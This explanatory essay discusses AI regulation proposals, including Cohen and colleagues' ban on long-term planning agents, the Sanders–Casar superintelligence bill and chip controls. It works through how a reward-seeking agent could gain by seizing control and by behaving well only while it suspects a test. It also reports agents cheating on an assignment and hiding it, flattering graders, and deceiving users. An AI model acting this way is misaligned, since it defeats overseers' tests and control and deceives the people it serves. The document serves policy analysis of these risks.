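A law could hold companies to their limits without specifying the technical details. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, partly does this by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. But it defines those incidents in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a false tip that went to a spam folder almost certainly doesn't count. A company may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

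Utah's agreement with Nolla is stricter, because the company needs the state's consent to change its plan. A similar rule could let the largest developers tighten a limit at any time, but require them to show an outside body their evidence before loosening one. Anthropic could still have cut off internet access overnight. To restore it, the company would have to show the outside body that the monitoring worked, perhaps by planting violations in its own tests and counting how many the software caught.

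The rule might make companies slower to adopt limits, since a limit that is hard to lift is riskier to try. It would help to give the outside reviewers short deadlines and let a limit lapse if they missed one. The reviewers would also need enough expertise to understand the evidence, and few people outside AI companies have it.

Reporting duties would be easier to introduce. A company whose model enters someone else's system, or sends false information to a public body, could be required to tell the people affected within a few days, however small the damage. It would also have to monitor any internet-connected test as it ran, because otherwise it could avoid the duty by not looking. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so these notices should be private at first. Such notices would have reached the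 companies that hadn't noticed the break-ins, and the police in Philadelphia could have deleted the tip in July.

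## Proposals to forbid building the most capable systems

Outside reviewers who held Anthropic to its limits would need evidence that a system was safe, mostly from tests. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that for some systems no test could show they are safe, so the law should stop developers from building them. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, wrote the article for the journal *Science* with legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and two of the best-known computer scientists in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

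In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban "superintelligent" AI and any system with certain warning signs. The bill's wording may cover the models that run personal agents, though it is not mainly about those agents.

### How an agent could gain by taking control

Cohen and colleagues want to restrict long-term planning agents. In a 2024 podcast from the Center for AI Policy, Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to favor the one it predicts will best advance a given goal over a long period. His main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software gives the agent a numerical reward for doing well and adjusts the agent to increase that reward.

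People can withhold a reward-seeking agent's reward or switch the agent off. Cohen argues that very advanced agents of this kind will be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising it requires removing anything that might interrupt it, including people.

To put numbers on the incentive, say an agent earns one point for each day it runs, and at the end of each day there is a 1% chance that people switch it off for good. It can keep working, or it can try once, at the start, to seize control of its own reward. The attempt has a 50% chance of success, after which nobody can ever switch it off. If the attempt fails, people switch it off at once and it earns nothing. An agent that keeps working for *T* days can expect

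1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … (*T* terms) = (1 − 0.99ᵀ) / 0.01

points, and one that tries to seize control can expect half of *T*.

| How far ahead the agent plans | Points expected from working | Points expected from seizing control | Chance of success that would make the attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9.6 | 5 | 96% |
| 100 days | 63 | 50 | 63% |
| 1,000 days | 100 | 500 | 10% |

The agent that plans ten days ahead does better by working, while the one that plans 1,000 days ahead does five times better by seizing control. This is why the proposal is about *long-term* planning. The agent doesn't have to dislike people, or value its survival for any other reason, to seize control.

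Cohen made the argument more carefully in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. That version assumes the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and gathers information when the benefit outweighs what it must give up. The agent must not rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would bring it more reward, and finding out must not require it to give up an enormous amount. Finally, some action available to it must succeed in tampering with the reward. Cohen told the podcast that his conclusion applies only to agents that meet these conditions, and that the paper doesn't predict whether anyone will build one.

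### Good behaviour in a test

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from Cohen's research centre, CHAI, describes the problem with testing. Testers want to know whether a system would escape human control if it could, but they can't safely give it a real chance, only a fake one in a sandbox. Cohen expects this to work until an agent recognises the test, and then to fail immediately, because that agent has a reason to behave until its developers release it. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the method works on the leading agents at the time, and none of them would apply to the first agent that recognised the test.

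In the same example, if the agent that plans 1,000 days ahead thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a test, where any attempt to seize control must fail, an attempt is worth only 50 points to it. Working is worth 100, so it works. After its release, it puts the chance of a test at 10%, which makes an attempt worth 450. The agent would therefore pass every test that it suspected strongly enough and then try to seize control, which the tests were meant to rule out.

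Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how likely it thought it was, just as a person can wonder whether each unexpected phone call is a scam without concluding that nearly all of them are.

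The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did, that the model had a goal to hide, or how often the same thought occurs during ordinary work. If the thought is just as common there, the model can't use it to tell a test from a real task. A better experiment would give the model the same tasks with and without the signs of a test and compare its behaviour.

The limited evidence on behaviour is mixed. In Anthropic's simulations of its break-ins, the newer models acted harmfully after stating that their surroundings were simulated, whereas Cohen's agent would have behaved well. The 96% figure still makes a clean test result less reassuring, because testers can't rule out that the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

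### The controls they propose

Cohen and colleagues mainly propose a ban on building long-term planning agents above some level of capability. According to an abstract of their article, they would support the ban with mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that a regulator could find an unlawful project before it produced an agent. They also want strict controls on the resources developers would need.

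A regulator can't safely measure an agent's ability to escape human control, so it would need indirect measures. Cohen suggested a list of dangerous capabilities that would indicate this ability, along with estimates of the computing power and kind of training needed to produce them. He called the number of calculations used in training a crude measure, and in 2024 he couldn't say whether the threshold should be "10 to the 20 something" or "10 to the 30 something", which could differ by a factor of billions.

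Systems below the threshold would be exempt. Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, because they would do roughly what a person would have done, however good the imitation became. To stop other countries from building the banned agents, the United States could restrict those countries' access to hardware, or sign treaties with them and verify compliance.

Cohen accepts that the ban would prohibit some long-term planning agents that would be "not only benign but magnificent", but says nobody yet knows how to identify or make them. He would relax the rules once researchers do. His proposal therefore leaves less room for granting permission in stages than Osogami's cap on consecutive actions, which a developer could raise with evidence from shorter runs. Boddy and Joseph's proposed ceilings on agency, by contrast, would let a developer build a capable model and reduce its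 persistence.

### Are today's assistants such agents?

An assistant booking the trip to Lisbon compares plans and chooses the one that best serves its user's goal, but the goal is a few days' holiday and the work may take only minutes. A Dot that watches the price of a television for weeks seems closer to the definition, though it may still be doing a series of short jobs. How far ahead its training rewarded it for planning matters more. A model that developers reward separately for each finished task has no obvious reason to sacrifice one task for an advantage a month later.

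Cohen has used the same idea to design a safer agent, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and seeks only the reward it receives there. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the agent's episode before opening the door, so nothing the agent said can affect the outside world until it has no more reward to gain. Cohen thinks developers could build this but admits that an agent cut off from the economy would be inconvenient. It couldn't book a hotel, for example, or do the other tasks in the outside world that make personal agents useful.

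In September 2024 Cohen said that technically he would call chatbots "reinforcement learners, just not very strong ones", because their ability came mostly from imitating human text. An exemption for imitators might have covered many chatbots then, but it would cover fewer now, because companies also train models on long tasks that software grades, like the ones Anthropic had to repair in April 2026.

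To fall under the proposal, an agent must also be capable of escaping human control and taking over infrastructure, and nothing in the 2026 break-ins comes close to that. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment. It also reports, most worryingly, that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. This is evidence of deception for a short-term result, finishing the assignment, with no sign of a plan to stay in control afterwards. On balance, Dots and Muse fall outside the proposal, but a successor that a company trained to run somebody's business for a year might fall within it.

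### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Cohen complained on the podcast that many academics dismiss his argument as speculation without saying which step is wrong. The best reply, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by the AI researcher Alex Turner, disputes the step from being trained with reward to wanting it. Turner argues that reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely and shapes what an agent comes to value, but that the agent may never value reward itself.

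For instance, an assistant whose developers rewarded it for booking the right hotels might come to value following instructions, or might only develop a set of useful habits. The table of points would then be little help in predicting what it will do, because the assistant wouldn't be trying to earn points, even if it could get 500 by seizing control.

Cohen concedes that people often don't seek reward itself. Many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and he says scientists don't understand the brain well enough to explain why. He expects capable reinforcement learners to seek reward, because in a complicated world an agent that explores what brings reward and acts on what it learns should earn more than one that follows fixed habits. If he is right, training on a wider range of tasks would make reward-seeking more likely.

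The notes that Mythos Preview wrote to "the reviewer" during training give him some support, but flattering a grader is much less extreme than disabling it.

Turner's argument undermines the claim that advanced training will reliably produce an agent that seizes control. But developers still can't check which kind of agent a training run has produced, and Cohen's case for a ban depends only on that. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Cohen wants developers to show that a system is safe before they build it. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely will want evidence of danger before supporting a ban.

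### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. The bill covers systems based on what they can do, whether or not they plan over a long period. The table below combines the accounts of its contents in Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

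| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Forbid AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| "Precursor" traits | Forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits |
| Pause | Stop work at once on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations |
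| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Set safety rules, receive plans before development starts, approve systems before release and grant charters to companies that build or sell advanced AI |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases, for reckless violations as well as intentional ones |
| Other countries | Require the new department and the State Department to pursue agreements banning superintelligence |

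The precursor traits include a system's ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The penalties in the September 3 proposal also include a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as the forced dissolution of a company.

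The main definition changed before the sponsors introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan's account of the introduced text, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is narrower, but it still depends on which humans the system is compared with. A model might easily outperform the average adult at most written tasks and still do worse than the best specialist at many of them.

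The threshold for the pause, 10²⁵ operations in training, is more precise. If one AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach it. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify the most powerful general-purpose models. A company can calculate how many operations it will use before training starts, but it can't do the same for a trait that appears only afterwards.

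The end of the pause is much less certain, because it would last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, while one who wanted the pause to end could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. A fixed end date, which Congress could vote to extend, would prevent a president from using vacancies to prolong the pause.

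### Would the bill outlaw a Dot?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, says the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies develop today. The best evidence for this comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when announcing it that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are precursor traits under the bill, and either would be enough to outlaw a model.

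The claim is easiest to test on a particular product, such as a Dot running on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched it with.

| Test in the bill | Does the Dot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Possibly, depending on which humans |
| Took 10²⁵ or more operations to train | Almost certainly |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably, if the sponsors are right about current models, though its tools may prevent it |
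| Can get around restrictions and hack into computers | Also probably, on the sponsors' account, unless its safeguards work |
| Can help design weapons of mass destruction | Unclear, because it depends on how much help counts |
| Can deceive humans | Yes, read literally |
| Can modify its own functions | Perhaps, if storing new rules and memories counts |

Deception is the clearest case. Meta's Muse told a buyer in Toronto "yep I'm here!" when the seller was out, and any language model that can write a false sentence can deceive people too. On this reading, the bill would forbid Dots and even the simplest chatbots, including ones far too weak to threaten anybody.

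A court might read the bill more narrowly. Reason quotes it as defining a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a judge could decide that minor lies don't count. A judge might also treat the Dot, with its restricted tools and safeguards, as a different system from the model underneath, though OpenAI would still possess the model. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But a company facing prison sentences for recklessness is unlikely to rely on a narrow reading. Reason is largely right about the text, even if the sponsors didn't intend it to cover everything it seems to.

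OpenClaw may be even more likely than a Dot to fall under the ban. It can install new skills and rewrite its own code, which almost exactly fits the trait of modifying its own functions. Since the bill also forbids possession, an American who keeps OpenClaw on a laptop to answer email could be committing an offence.

Defining the traits more exactly would solve much of this. For AI research, the law could limit how much a system speeds up the work. A system that lets a team do a year's work in four months, for example, speeds it up threefold. In a related measurement, the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research, according to Reason. Such estimates are still rough, and METR's covers one company, but a court could decide whether a system exceeds a numerical limit.

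Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This bill would not cover shopping agents and would focus on the ability that could most quickly produce a system nobody can control. Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the shorter bill would need to add a definition.

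### Prospects in the new Congress

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story (Cappelletti, 2026), gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November the Democrats won both houses, and they take control in January 2027. The bill lapses when the old Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

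President Trump would very likely veto such a ban. He told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. The White House has chosen a lighter approach. A new task force will carry out an accord with six leading AI developers, and the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Other governments are also reluctant to create new regulators. Forkast reports that the G20 countries endorsed principles in early September that advise against new bodies specifically for AI.

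A narrower bill on recursive self-improvement has better prospects, and Casar thinks it might win Republican votes. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence, and a Labour MP has introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

People who worry about superintelligence disagree about the American bill. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed statements supporting it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

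Polls suggest that the public wants firm rules, but the results depend on the question. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The first answer supports a pause that could end, and only the second supports the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

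In 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Four in five chose the first and 9% the second. This is strong support for regulation, but a person could choose the first option and still oppose banning any AI system. Both polls also predate the sale of personal agents such as Muse and the break-ins of 2026, so opinion may have changed. To measure support for this bill, a pollster would have to ask whether people would stop the development of more capable AI even if that delayed new medicines and other countries carried on.

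### The cost of waiting

The technology think tank ITIF objects mainly that a ban would delay AI's benefits. In *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, calls a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

The objection is serious, because people who die during a pause can't benefit from a cure found after it. If more capable AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a two-year pause would lead to two million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a simple count of expected deaths would justify the pause if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 4,000. Anyone who finds Cohen's argument even somewhat plausible will think a pause could reduce the risk by more than that.

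But the calculation assumes that the pause reduces the risk. If researchers learn nothing in those two years about how to control advanced agents, the pause only postpones the danger and does very little to justify the two million deaths. A pause is therefore easier to defend if the law also funds safety research and specifies what evidence would end it. Under a permanent ban, the deaths would increase every year. Over 50 years, the same assumption gives 50 million deaths, and the ban would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 160 to offset them.

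Both estimates also depend on how much of the benefit requires the forbidden systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping access to current AI that is safe. Under such an agreement, doctors and scientists could keep finding new uses for existing models. The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill might rule out those models too, which is another reason to rewrite the traits.

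### If other countries carry on

Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. If he is right, an American ban would let someone else win.

Building the most capable system first is an advantage only if the winner can control it. If Cohen is right, a country that builds a sufficiently advanced long-term planning agent loses control of it. If Cohen is wrong, the winner might gain a great deal of power over everyone else. A government that isn't sure has reason to fear both outcomes, and governments' fear of each other pushes them to go faster. Each might prefer that nobody built such an agent, but none will want to stop alone.

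The sponsors respond by calling for diplomacy. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes agreements to keep superintelligence from being developed anywhere in the world. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate one with President Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. But the bill's pause would start immediately, even without an agreement with China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international deal.

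If the leading country pauses briefly, it loses only part of its lead and could show that it is serious about a treaty. A long pause is harder to sustain. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, concludes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that almost any restraint can last only if countries can verify that their rivals are restraining themselves too. The bill could therefore make the permanent ban unconditional but tie any extension of the pause to progress on verification.

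### Controlling the chips

Inspectors can detect the hardware used to train a leading model more easily than they can detect an algorithm. Barnett describes a system, based on the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, in which governments would forbid any training run above a set amount of computing power. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other countries check that they were complying. Existing models could keep running.

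Training is the best point to intervene because it takes so much equipment. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. A handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett thinks tracking new chips from the factory would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, some of which smugglers have taken across borders without leaving records.

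Any fixed threshold gets weaker with time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips reached the bill's threshold in 29 days. At those rates, the same chips would need between about 12 hours and 10 days to reach the same ability a year later.

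| Time from now | Chips needed for the same ability in 29 days, slow estimate | Fast estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 year | 3,333 | 167 |
| 2 years | 1,111 | 3 |
| 3 years | 370 | Fewer than 1 |

A regulator would have years to adjust the threshold at the slow rate, but at the fast rate the equipment would fit in a spare room by the second year. Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict some research to keep the threshold useful for more than a few months, perhaps by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. That would seriously restrict scientific freedom, and a state with a secret military programme would be unlikely to admit the interviewers.

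Developers could also get around a limit on training by spreading a run across many small sites that each stay below the monitored size. Or they could let a smaller model compute for longer before answering, which often improves its performance. Osogami similarly criticizes training thresholds for missing agents whose ability comes from computation while they run. His cap on consecutive actions would apply to those agents, but only if someone could inspect them.

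Barnett is most worried about what happens after someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or one that could substantially help to build such a model. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive, so a government could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Regulators would then have to monitor even small groups of chips to make sure nobody was running the model.

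By that definition, the exemption for existing models may already be out of date. Barnett would let them run because they aren't catastrophically dangerous, but if METR is right about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, some of them might already count as helping to build a dangerous successor. The models behind personal agents have many of the same abilities, such as writing and running code. A regulator could leave Dots alone but restrict the use of those models for AI research inside the companies, where it would have far fewer users to inspect.

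Barnett argues that governments can keep open the option of restricting AI development at fairly low cost. They could start by requiring chip makers to record who buys large numbers of AI chips, and data centres to report where the chips are. Such a register would also help enforce a temporary pause or a treaty, and Congress could create it without first agreeing on what superintelligence is.
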